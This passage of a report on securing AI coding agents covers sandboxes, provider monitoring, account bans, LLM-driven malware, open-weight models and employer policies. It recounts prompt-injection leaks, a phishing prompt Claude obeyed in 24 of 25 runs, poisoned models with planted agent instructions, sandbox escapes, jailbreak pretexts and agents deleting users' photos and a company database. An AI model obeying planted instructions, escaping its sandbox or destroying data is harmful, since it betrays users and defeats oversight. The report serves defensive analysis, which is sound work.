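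Sandlock can also change its rules during a run. For example, it could allow network access while a package manager installs something, then withdraw it when the tests begin. It can also run parts of a task under different limits, so that one part reads private data without network access and another uses the network without seeing the data. Both features address a problem with fixed rules, which have to allow everything a task will ever need. But the programmer still has to divide the task sensibly, and a hijacked part can still pass false information to the next one.

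### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, files and running programs. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, mainly because Cowork is for office workers rather than programmers. Programmers need their agents to use the tools already installed on their computers, which is much harder from inside a virtual machine.

Cowork's virtual machine runs Linux on top of the virtualization features in macOS or Windows. Anthropic mounts two folders in it, the user's chosen workspace and a ".claude" folder, and code inside the virtual machine can't see anything else on the host. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. The virtual machine receives a temporary access token with limited permissions, and Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's own login.

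Anthropic describes six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them work from outside the virtual machine, so they would keep working even if the agent gained complete control inside it.

None of this protects the workspace itself. The Cowork user who lost 15 years of family photographs had asked the agent to organise a desktop, so it had a legitimate reason to change the files there. Anthropic lets users mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The last option would have suited this task, although an agent that can change a file might still be able to overwrite its contents.

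In Cowork's first version, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could exempt a command from confinement. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that decides which commands to confine, so planted text or a careless approval can result in a command running outside the sandbox.

But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host but kept running generated code inside the virtual machine. It says this had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still controls what that code can reach. That seems right for a faulty command, but it is less clear for a fault in the client, because the part of the program that interprets the model's output now runs on the host, where a bug can do more damage.

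### A leak through an approved address

Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of approved addresses included api.anthropic.com. Someone outside the company reported that an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions by reading other files in the workspace and uploading them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

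No flaw in the virtual machine made this possible, and the proxy followed its rules. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations but now describes it as a grant of capabilities, because allowing a destination allows everything anyone can do there. In this case, that included uploading files to a stranger's account.

Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second proxy inside the machine. It checks traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests that carry the machine's own token, so a key hidden in a file no longer works. Anthropic could do this because it runs the service receiving the requests and knows exactly what a legitimate Cowork request contains. An equally precise rule for GitHub or another company's service would be much harder to write.

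More detailed rules can help in some cases. Sandlock, for example, can allow some types of request to a website and block others. But such a rule might not have stopped the leak from Cowork, because uploading a file to Anthropic can be a normal request. The attacker's upload differed from a normal one in the account it went to.

By default, Claude Code's proxy filters traffic by the site name that the program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program may be able to use an approved name to reach an unapproved site. Anthropic also warns against approving broad sites such as github.com, which is on Cursor's default list.

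In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that, with Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, programs outside the sandbox trusted files that the agent had written inside it.

### Why people turn sandboxes off

Sandboxes can make agents more convenient as well as safer, because a client doesn't need approval for commands that can't do much harm. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Betts and colleagues report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the companies counted different things in different products, and neither measures how much damage the sandbox prevented. But they do suggest that users have a practical reason to keep a sandbox on.

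The benefit disappears when the sandbox keeps blocking ordinary work. Many builds and tests need access that a simple sandbox denies. Anthropic's list of problems with its own sandbox includes:

- Docker doesn't work inside it.
- On a Mac, Git can't connect to servers over SSH.
- Some command-line tools for cloud services can't verify secure connections on a Mac.
- Most database programs can't reach their servers.

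The usual remedy is to exclude the tool from the sandbox, which gives it the user's full access. This can undo more of the protection than the user expects, because if the excluded tool acts on a file in the workspace, Claude can write that file and have the tool run it outside the sandbox. Programmers who use Docker all day can't avoid some exclusions, so their list of trusted tools may have to include some of the most powerful ones on the machine.

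Agents can also get stuck retrying a blocked command, as Cursor's agent often did when the company first tested its sandbox. Agents recovered much better after Cursor changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, suggest asking for more access. This helps users finish tasks, but it also produces more requests to leave the sandbox, which a user or an automatic reviewer must judge.

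People may turn the protection off because that is easier than fixing it. Working out which folder or website a tool needs can take several attempts, while full access takes one setting and fixes every such problem. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there had to either approve nearly every command or run everything without restrictions. A sandbox that often fails leaves users with much the same choice. Betts and colleagues wrote that a third of requests on the systems Cursor supported ran in its sandbox, though that was before Cursor made a sandboxed mode its recommended default in May 2026.

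No setting fully removes the conflict between safety and usefulness. Anthropic points out that an agent inside any boundary can still leak data it can read if it has network access, and can still change the project if the project folder is writable. Blocking both network and write access would be very safe, but a coding agent then couldn't install a package or fix a bug. A sandbox also doesn't change what the client sends to the provider.

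The best setting depends on the task. An agent that fixes bugs in one project can usually work inside one folder, with access to a short list of websites. For the user with the full disk, it is safer to let the agent search the disk with read-only access, and then delete files only in the package cache, than to give it write access to the whole home folder. The agent then cannot delete "old_export".

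## What the provider can see and stop from its own side

A sandbox limits what a command can do on the host, even if the provider never learns that the command ran. Most of the provider's controls run on its servers, so they can act only on text that passes through those servers. The client is the exception, because the provider writes it but it runs on the user's machine.

| Control | What it acts on | When it works |
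|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The model's tendency to refuse, or to check before acting | Before execution |
| Limiting who can use a model | Access to the most capable models | Before execution |
| Scanning on the server | Prompts, answers, proposed commands and returned output | Before each command and again after it |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | Patterns across many requests | Often after some harm, but before later attempts |
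| Updating or restricting the client | Permission checks, default settings and the sandbox | Before and during execution, on machines that have the update |

When someone copies a command out of a chat, the main protections are the model's training and any filter on its answers. But people can sometimes talk a model out of refusing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker, apparently linked to China, who asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini refused at first, but gave useful answers after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant, so a model that refused them all would also refuse to help students and security staff.

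The provider can scan traffic in both directions on its own servers. Anthropic uses the automatic reviewer to judge commands before they run, and a second check to scan what comes back from the host, including file contents, web pages and command output. If the returned text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the second check adds a warning but still passes the text to the model, so how the agent responds still depends on the model.

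Auto mode also checks the work that one agent hands to another. The second agent receives its assignment where a user's request would normally go, so everything in it looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the assignment before the handover, while it can still compare it with the user's request. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer checks its actions and attaches a warning if it finds a problem, but doesn't discard the results.

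The provider can monitor and intervene only between commands. Once a process has started on the laptop, the provider can end the session to prevent the next command, but the process keeps running.

The provider has more influence over a user's machine through client updates than through anything it does on its own servers. Anthropic used client updates to fix the flaws that let a project's code run before the trust prompt. But an update doesn't reach people who postpone it or who use another company's client.

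The provider can also keep a model back. Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to ship.

### What reaches the server

Suppose the agent on the laptop with the full disk deletes the three folders. The provider's servers receive the user's request, the list of folder sizes, the deletion command and any text the command returned. Deletion commands usually print nothing when they succeed, so even the provider's complete record of the conversation doesn't show that "old_export" held ten years of photographs.

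Other commands return text that shows little about their effects. An install command may report that it added one package, whatever the package's install script did. Later runs of a scheduled script and commands copied out of a chat return nothing to the provider.

A provider can scan a request while answering it, but it needs records to investigate an account afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered some business customers terms under which they don't keep prompts and answers. Under those terms, the provider has to check each request more or less in isolation, even though an attack may be recognisable only from many requests together.

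Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google also sell access to other companies' models. The cloud company holds the customer's account and runs the requests, so the model's maker may not see the prompts or the customer's name, depending on the contract. The maker may also need the cloud company's help to close the account.

Independent clients cause a similar problem. PocketOS, for example, lost its database to a Cursor agent running a Claude model. When a client like Cursor sends requests through its own account with the provider, the provider's customer is Cursor. If the provider closed that account to stop one user, it would cut off every other Cursor user too.

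Some middlemen are criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, describes resellers that offer cheap access to Claude using stolen keys, and replace each key when its allowance runs out. The provider sees these requests under the name of the company whose key was stolen. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model instead of Claude, while its software stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. Criminals have also distributed password stealers disguised as Claude Code, and the provider can't help people who installed one by updating the real client.

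### When the user supplies the harmful instruction

Many of the provider's checks compare what the agent does with what the user wanted. This works well against instructions planted in a file. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to upload the user's passwords, Anthropic's reviewer can block the upload without seeing the file, because the user never asked for the upload in their messages.

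This comparison failed in the phishing exercise of February 2026. The employee had pasted in the researcher's prompt, so the request to send out cloud keys arrived in the user's own message and there was no mismatch for a filter to detect. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs.

Those 25 runs are good evidence that a well-written prompt can work almost every time (the true rate for the one used here is probably between 80% and nearly 100%). But they all used the same prompt, so they don't show how often phishing of this kind succeeds in general. The exercise also doesn't show how often people fall for such an email, since Anthropic describes only one employee who did.

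A provider could instead forbid certain actions no matter who asks for them. Auto mode, which Anthropic announced the following month, has rules against sending private data outside, though Anthropic doesn't report trying the phishing prompt on it. Such rules are difficult to apply because programmers routinely send keys to outside services so their software can log in, and a rule has to distinguish legitimate services from others. By default, auto mode's reviewer trusts only the project the user is working on, and users can add their company's own systems to the list. An attacker who can persuade someone to paste a prompt might also persuade them to add an address to that list.

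The clearest evidence of deception was in the researcher's email, which never reached the model.

### What account monitoring has caught

Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity. According to a law firm's commentary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them (about 560) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The 832 include only the bans that Anthropic could study in detail, and its September report doesn't give overall figures for misuse either, according to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026). Nobody outside the company can therefore estimate what share of misuse it catches.

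Providers also use information from outside their own logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners and public sources alongside the company's detection tools. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to develop malware. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work on Telegram.

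Attackers sometimes reveal details of their operations in their prompts. An Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. The greatest advantage of server-side monitoring is probably that a provider can see an attack while it is being prepared, before any victim has anything to report.

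But the cases in Anthropic's September report had gone well beyond preparation:

| Operation | What the attackers achieved | Evidence about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage linked to Russia | Over 300,000 identity records from one government authority | Not given |
| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | More than a terabyte of data from one technology company | Used one stolen AI key for about three weeks |
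| A lone political hacker | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Ran for a month on stolen AI keys |
| Attacks on AI companies | AI keys from at least one vendor | Attacked about 30 companies in four days |

Anthropic rarely says when it first noticed an operation, so the delay before a ban is hard to calculate. The attacks were fast. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Even a review that took one working day would have been too late for that victim, though it could still have protected later ones.

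Stolen keys lengthen the delay. The requests come from a real company's account with a history of normal use, and the lone hacker rotated between keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. Blocking the key also cuts off the victim's own products. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and never broke into its own.

The provider also has to find a few attackers among millions of ordinary users. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the harmless ones. Among a million accounts, it would flag 90 malicious accounts and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flagged account in a hundred would deserve a ban. These figures are invented, but any monitor looking for rare misuse has the same problem. Much of the legitimate traffic also comes from security professionals, whose work looks like an attack because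 they test systems by attacking them.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. That is encouraging, but attackers may also have preferred models that were cheaper or easier to get, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detected.

### After the ban

A ban stops the account from sending further requests, but it doesn't remove code the model has already written or malware already on a victim's machine. The Russia-linked group, for example, had scheduled jobs that automatically renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage. Anthropic says it shares what it learns with authorities, other companies and, in some cases, the victims, who are the ones able to remove such code.

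The people behind a banned account can come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Each provider then sees only one part of the operation, and that part may look harmless.

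By May 2026, ban evasion was available as a service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that automatically registers accounts, uses up their free trials and moves on to new ones, so its users lose very little when an account is banned.

Attack methods also spread. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it disclosed two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A year after the detection, the company reported that every type of attacker it investigated was using the same approach, in which agents carry out most of an attack. Anyone can now download open-source software that provides much of what such attacks require. Banning the original group couldn't have prevented the approach from spreading.

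Bans still have some value because they take up attackers' time and sometimes expose the rest of an operation. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says all of them failed.

### Malware that asks a model for commands

Ordinary malware contains its commands or receives them from the attacker. Some newer malware gets them from a language model while it runs. The victim's machine then executes AI-generated code for an attacker, and the victim may never have used an AI product.

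The first case that Google found in a live operation was PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine in 2025. It was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompted a model called Qwen2.5-Coder for commands to collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents, ran the commands without checking them, and sent the results to the attacker. Technical staff might request similar commands to make a backup, so a filter that looked at a single request would have had little basis for blocking it.

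Most of the other known examples are experiments, or at least have no confirmed victims:

| Malware | Model it asks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's machine | Used in attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | A language model that writes its scripts | Proof of concept |
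| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Not linked to any attack |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Works on Android phones; Google names no victims |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | Use in attacks not confirmed |

PROMPTFLUX was meant to rewrite its own code to avoid recognition by antivirus software, but its author had switched that function off, and Google judged that it couldn't yet compromise a machine. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on HONESTCUE, which uses Gemini to generate code that downloads and runs a second piece of malware. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google believes one person or a small group was testing the idea.

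Relying on a hosted model is a weakness for the attacker. If all copies of the malware contain the same access key, the provider can cancel that key and disable the AI part of every copy. No other control in this section can affect so many infected machines at once. Google has disabled accounts and other resources connected with PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY.

Attackers have started to plan for providers cutting off their access. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new Gemini keys without reinstalling it. CLOSEDQUORUM, which the security company Cisco Talos described in September 2026, queries up to four models about what to do next and follows the winning vote. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) explains that it can keep running if one of the services drops out, so one provider acting alone wouldn't stop it. Neely (2026), in *When command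 and control moves into model APIs*, notes that the public sample contains only dummy keys and that Talos hasn't confirmed any real use, so the sample is so far evidence only of a possible design.

QUIETVAULT is harder to cut off. Like the malware in the Nx packages, it uses AI tools that the victim has already installed, so its requests would normally go through the victim's account. Closing that account would lock out the victim, but the provider could still refuse the requests if it recognised them.

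Hugging Face hosted Qwen2.5-Coder, the model PROMPTSTEAL used, and could cancel the access tokens, which Google thinks were probably stolen. But the model is open-weight, so the group behind the malware could download it and run it on its own server. The malware would then need only a new address, and there would be no provider to report the abuse to.

Defenders can look for the requests instead. Talos has released CAIRN, a free set of tools for finding malware that uses AI, according to *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026).

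### Open-weight models

Users can run open-weight models without going through the provider. If another company hosts the model, that company can scan requests and close accounts much as the model's maker would. If the model runs on the user's own machine, the only control described here that remains is the model's training, and the user can change that too. The sandbox, permission prompts and backups still work because they don't depend on the provider.

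When a model runs locally, command output, including any password in it, doesn't have to leave the machine, so there need be no session records on someone else's server to steal. But if the model is faulty, the provider can't replace it for everyone, as it could with a hosted model. Each owner has to replace their own downloaded copy.

It is unclear how many people run local agents on these models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that downloads of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had risen nearly 1,000% since January. That shows growing interest, but one company may download a model hundreds of times for its servers, and many people who download a model never give it shell access.

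The same evaluation is among the best evidence on how well these models resist hijacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, gave agents tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions there. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using leading US models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, stole login details, and downloaded and ran malware. When prompted with a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

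The gap has since narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a newer Chinese model, which CAISI considers probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. CAISI then used an automated system that kept developing new attacks against GLM-5.2 and the models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US ones.

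CAISI tested the US models with their server-side safeguards and the open-weight models without any, since someone running a model at home wouldn't have them. The comparison therefore reflects what users get, but it doesn't separate the effect of the safeguards from differences between the models themselves. The test agents worked with emails, calendars and documents, and the adaptive attacks covered only one malicious task, so the results for a coding agent with a shell could be quite different.

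Most people would also not run GLM-5.2 on a laptop, since CAISI needed data-centre chips to run it. Laptop owners are more likely to choose much smaller models, which invent package names most often. The GLM-5.2 result is weak evidence of how easily those smaller models are hijacked.

Refusals offer even less protection against someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model. CAISI warns that people who run one themselves can get round its safeguards, for example by altering the model so that it stops refusing. Without being altered, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found the same with Kimi K3, an even stronger Chinese model whose maker planned to release its weights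 in July 2026.

These models are close behind the closed ones. On a set of narrow hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the gap was five months. Someone banned by Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore switch to a model only a few months behind on such tasks, if they can afford to buy or rent the hardware.

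The model file itself can also be malicious. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) covers five models that their uploaders advertised as "uncensored", meaning they wouldn't refuse requests. Two of the files contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The other three targeted local coding agents, with hidden instructions for any agent with shell access to download and run the attacker's script.

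Unlike ordinary prompt injection, this attack doesn't need the agent to read anything containing the attacker's text, because the text arrives with the model. A user who kept the agent away from strangers' files and web pages would still be exposed. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by November 27, when all five were still online. That figure isn't the number of infected computers, and the uploader of the first two models added the text that triggers the malware only on November 26. Hugging Face can take the models down, but it can't delete the copies on people's machines.

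## Employers' controls, professional norms and law

An employer can control an open-weight model on a laptop it owns, even though the model's provider cannot. It can delete the model, stop staff from installing programs or disconnect the laptop from the network. It can also choose which agents staff may use and fix many of the agents' settings in advance.

### Settings that users can't change

An employer can give Claude Code a policy that overrides users' own settings. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, the policy can block Claude from reading certain files, turn off bypass mode and make the client ignore every permission rule the employer didn't write. The last option would disable the broad rules many users have written, such as those allowing any Python command. It also disables users' own deny rules, so the employer has to copy any useful ones into the policy.

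The employer can install the policy with the device-management software that many companies already use to configure laptops, or Claude Code can download it from Anthropic's servers. The download is easier to set up but can leave Claude Code running without the current policy. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* says that Claude Code checks for a policy when it starts and then every hour. If the download fails on a machine that has never had a policy, Claude Code normally shows a warning and starts without one. It also skips the download in some sessions that use another company's model service or a custom server address, which is one way to run an open-weight model in Claude Code.

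An employer can block Claude Code from starting until it has downloaded a fresh policy. A network fault could then stop everyone's work, and sessions that skip the download would still start.

Employers who set Claude Code policies through both Anthropic's servers and device management can weaken their controls by accident. By default, Claude Code applies only the highest-ranked policy it finds, and a server policy outranks one from device management. Suppose the security team uses device management to stop Claude from reading the folder that holds cloud keys, and another team later publishes a server policy that only sets the default model. Claude Code would then stop applying the security team's policy, apart from a few special settings. A status command lists the skipped policy, but Claude Code doesn't show a warning. A newer option combines the two policies.

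Rules about commands match text, so a rule against the download tool curl doesn't match the same tool called by its full path. Anthropic therefore recommends enforcing network limits through the sandbox.

For Codex, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. Requirements can forbid full access, make automatic review compulsory and limit which tool servers run. If one policy leaves a setting blank, Codex uses the value from a lower-ranked policy, so the mistake with two teams is less likely. But Codex downloads policies on a "best-effort" basis, and if the download fails and it has no valid copy, it continues without one. On Windows, a ban on reading certain files applies to Codex's own file tools but not to the shell commands it runs.

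OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox and to get approval for connections to unfamiliar sites. Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* describes similar controls for its code editor.

Anyone with administrator rights on a laptop can edit Claude Code's policy, though device-management software can keep reinstalling it. The policy also applies only to Claude Code, so the same person could use a different agent or paste a command from a chat into the terminal.

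### The University of Vermont's rules

The University of Vermont published rules for AI agents in August 2026 that combine locked settings with instructions for staff. The university's *Claude Code Managed Settings* (2026) describes the locked settings, which limit the permission modes people can use and stop Claude Code from approving new permissions for itself. They also block or require approval for certain commands and access to places where computers commonly store passwords and keys.

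Macs also get Claude Code's sandbox, but Windows laptops don't because the sandbox can't run directly on Windows. Two colleagues under the same policy can therefore have quite different protection. As of August 31, the university had not deployed any of these settings but expected to within weeks. People with unmanaged devices can choose to download and install them.

UVM warns that the settings protect only well-known files and folders. It advises denying everything by default and allowing exceptions, which is safer than listing forbidden places because nobody has to think of every place in advance. The university's own settings mostly list forbidden places, presumably because a strict default would block a lot of ordinary work.

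UVM's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* adds that users cannot override a central rule that bars Claude's file tools from a file, but they can widen what sandboxed commands may read, because exceptions override bans in the sandbox's read rules. Anthropic offers a setting that makes only the employer's exceptions apply.

Instructions for users start from the principle that an agent's actions are the user's own. UVM's *Agentic AI Guidance* tells staff to give an agent only the files a task needs, remove its access afterwards and approve important actions before they happen. UVM's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* forbids unsupervised actions that involve sensitive data, money or system changes. Read strictly, this rule would bar an agent from installing a package unattended.

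The university also restricts which tools people use. UVM's *Anthropic Claude and Claude Code* lists Microsoft Copilot as the preferred assistant, and staff are asked to show a need before requesting Claude. But every Claude licence includes Claude Code, so someone who wants help summarising research papers also gets an agent that can run shell commands. Separate licences would fit the university's principle of giving only the access a task requires.

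### Credentials, identities and separate machines

Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when a job is finished. If PocketOS's access token had expired after its original task, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the database.

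The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity. Coding agents usually run under the user's account, so a log may record that an employee's account deleted a folder but not whether the employee or the agent did it. UVM's principle settles who is responsible for the deletion but doesn't help establish what happened.

The University of Cambridge's *Using docker sbx for Claude Code* teaches staff to run Claude Code in a Docker sandbox, which separates the agent from the rest of the laptop. Staff watch the network policy block a request and then allow the sites they need. The team stores the configuration in the project, so everyone working on it gets the same sandbox. The tutorial works only on Macs with Apple chips, so protection again depends on which laptop a person has.

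### Isolation hides the agent from endpoint monitoring

Many employers run endpoint monitoring software on work laptops. It records which programs start, what they open and where they connect, and it can stop a suspicious process. It works on commands a user pastes from a chat as well as those an agent runs.

Employers' monitoring software can't inspect what the agent does inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Security teams at companies evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why. The isolation that contains the agent also keeps other programs out, so the software detects only one process, the virtual machine itself.

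Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs, but says that "this is not the same as live monitoring". A log can help an investigator work out what happened, whereas live monitoring might stop a process before it finishes. Cowork also generates the logs itself, so they may leave out activity that independent software would have detected.

If an employer requires Cowork to run entirely inside the virtual machine, the strictest form of containment, the employer's Claude Code rules don't apply to the session. The device's Claude Code policy isn't present in the virtual machine, and Cowork sessions don't download the server policy.

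The agencies recommend both isolation and live monitoring, without explaining how to reconcile them in a case like this. An employer could build its own virtual machine and install monitoring software inside it, but an agent that gained administrator rights there might be able to switch the software off. The employer could also monitor shared folders and network connections from the host, since any harm to the laptop or the company has to pass through one of them and host software can usually observe both. The security team might then notice files disappearing, but not which command was responsible.

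Logs can also be incomplete when the agent runs directly on the user's laptop. *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, notes that OpenAI's Compliance API, which business customers use to collect activity records, doesn't cover Codex on users' own machines. Employers can turn on Codex's own reporting through default settings, but users can change those during a session. PromptArmor suggests a compulsory hook as a workaround.

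An agent may also be able to delete the evidence. In the agencies' example, an agent that installs security updates has permission to change almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

### Whether people follow the usual advice

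Programmers commonly advise one another to read a command before running it, keep a backup the agent can't reach and never give an agent credentials for live systems. There is good evidence that people often don't do the first of these. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, reports that many developers let their agents act without approval. Anthropic's usage data is consistent with this, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode.

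Most of the evidence about backups and credentials comes from accidents like the one at PocketOS. These accidents make ignoring the advice look more common than it is, because people who restore everything from a backup have less reason to write about what happened.

The rule about live systems is also hard to follow strictly, because people want agents partly to repair those systems. Anthropic says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to consider a year earlier. It thinks the benefits justify the risk if something limits the possible damage.

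Employers can schedule backups and withdraw old credentials centrally, and both measures keep working when staff are tired. They can't do the same for reading commands, because each one needs someone's attention. An employer with limited time would probably prevent more damage by fixing its backups than by reminding staff to read commands before running them.

### When the user has trusted a malicious project

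Companies disagree about how seriously to treat an attack that works only after the user has opened a malicious project. In July 2026 Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, published seven ways for an agent to get code to run outside its sandbox, mostly by writing files that other programs trusted. The three work at Pillar Security, and the companies responded to their reports quite differently:

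| Product | Flaws | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Three | Fixed |
| Codex | One | Fixed, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | One shared flaw | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Two | Google accepted both as valid but lowered their severity |

The Next Web reported at the time that Google had not patched the two Antigravity flaws. Google had called them difficult to exploit, because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. It also praised the reports as "of exceptional quality". OpenAI and Cursor responded mainly by releasing patches.

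Google's downgrade follows normal practice, since severity ratings are usually lower when an attack needs the victim's cooperation. One can also reasonably argue that programmers who trust a malicious project are exposed anyway, because they will probably build or test it, which runs the attacker's code.

A sandbox is supposed to protect the user when the agent encounters something hostile, so one that works only with honest projects provides little protection against attackers. The programmer may also have had good reason to trust the project, since the malicious instructions could arrive in a bug report or a package, according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*.

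In its response to Check Point, Anthropic used the user's acceptance of Claude Code's trust prompt as the dividing line, and for a hook that ran after acceptance it only clarified the warning. This rule is easy to apply, but a user who accepts may want to read the project, let a sandboxed agent edit it or run all of it with full permissions, and a single yes doesn't show which. A client could require separate approval before anything runs outside the sandbox.

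Cohen and colleagues argue that such flaws shouldn't be dismissed as "hard to exploit", because agents read untrusted material all day. Pillar sells software that monitors for programs running files that an agent wrote, so it benefits if companies take these flaws seriously. But OpenAI rated a flaw of this kind as high severity, which suggests that the concern isn't just marketing.

The classification affects how employers can respond to a flaw. Cursor's hook flaw has a CVE number, a public identifier that security scanners use to find outdated software, so an employer can search its laptops for the affected version and require an update. If a flaw has neither a CVE number nor a patch, someone at the company has to come across the research and decide whether to ban the product.

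### Official guidance

The agencies' joint advice is much more cautious than current practice. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice in August and also advised them to review and approve what agents do. The default settings of many coding agents conflict with that advice.

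The joint advice sets different tasks for the people who design agents, those who sell them and those who run them:

- **Designers** should build in points where a person can interrupt the agent, approve a decision or reverse an action. They should also make sure that an agent approved for low-risk work can't move on to something riskier by itself.
- **Vendors** should record the agent's actions by default, check outside components and make it possible to return to an earlier version.
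- **Organisations that run agents** should keep permissions narrow, extend them gradually and require human approval for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

It isn't clear whether automatic reviewers meet these recommendations. The agencies say designers or operators, not the AI system, must decide when a person's approval is necessary. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether each command can go ahead, though it follows rules that people wrote. The agencies also recommend having a second agent check tasks against policy before they run. An employer could follow both recommendations by having an automatic reviewer check routine commands and writing fixed rules that always send a few dangerous ones to a person.

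Compliance would be hard to establish. The agencies acknowledge that small changes in wording can alter the results of current tests and that these tests only partly reflect real use, which makes it "nearly impossible" to check an agent's security reliably.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, has also addressed AI-written code. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, argued in March 2026 that such code could make software safer if the tools had safeguards from the start, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. The magazine also reports that an NCSC blog post described AI-generated code as an intolerable risk for many organisations at present. The centre's requests to toolmakers include models that write secure code by default and fixed limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding tools must not propagate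 vulnerabilities, says NCSC head*. In advice reprinted by New Business, the NCSC tells organisations using agents to start small and plan for failures, including loss of control.

NIST, the US standards agency, proposed in August 2025 to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. The joint advice also refers organisations to NIST's zero-trust architecture, which requires a system to check each request instead of relying on an earlier approval. A trust prompt that a user answers once, when opening a project, does almost the opposite.

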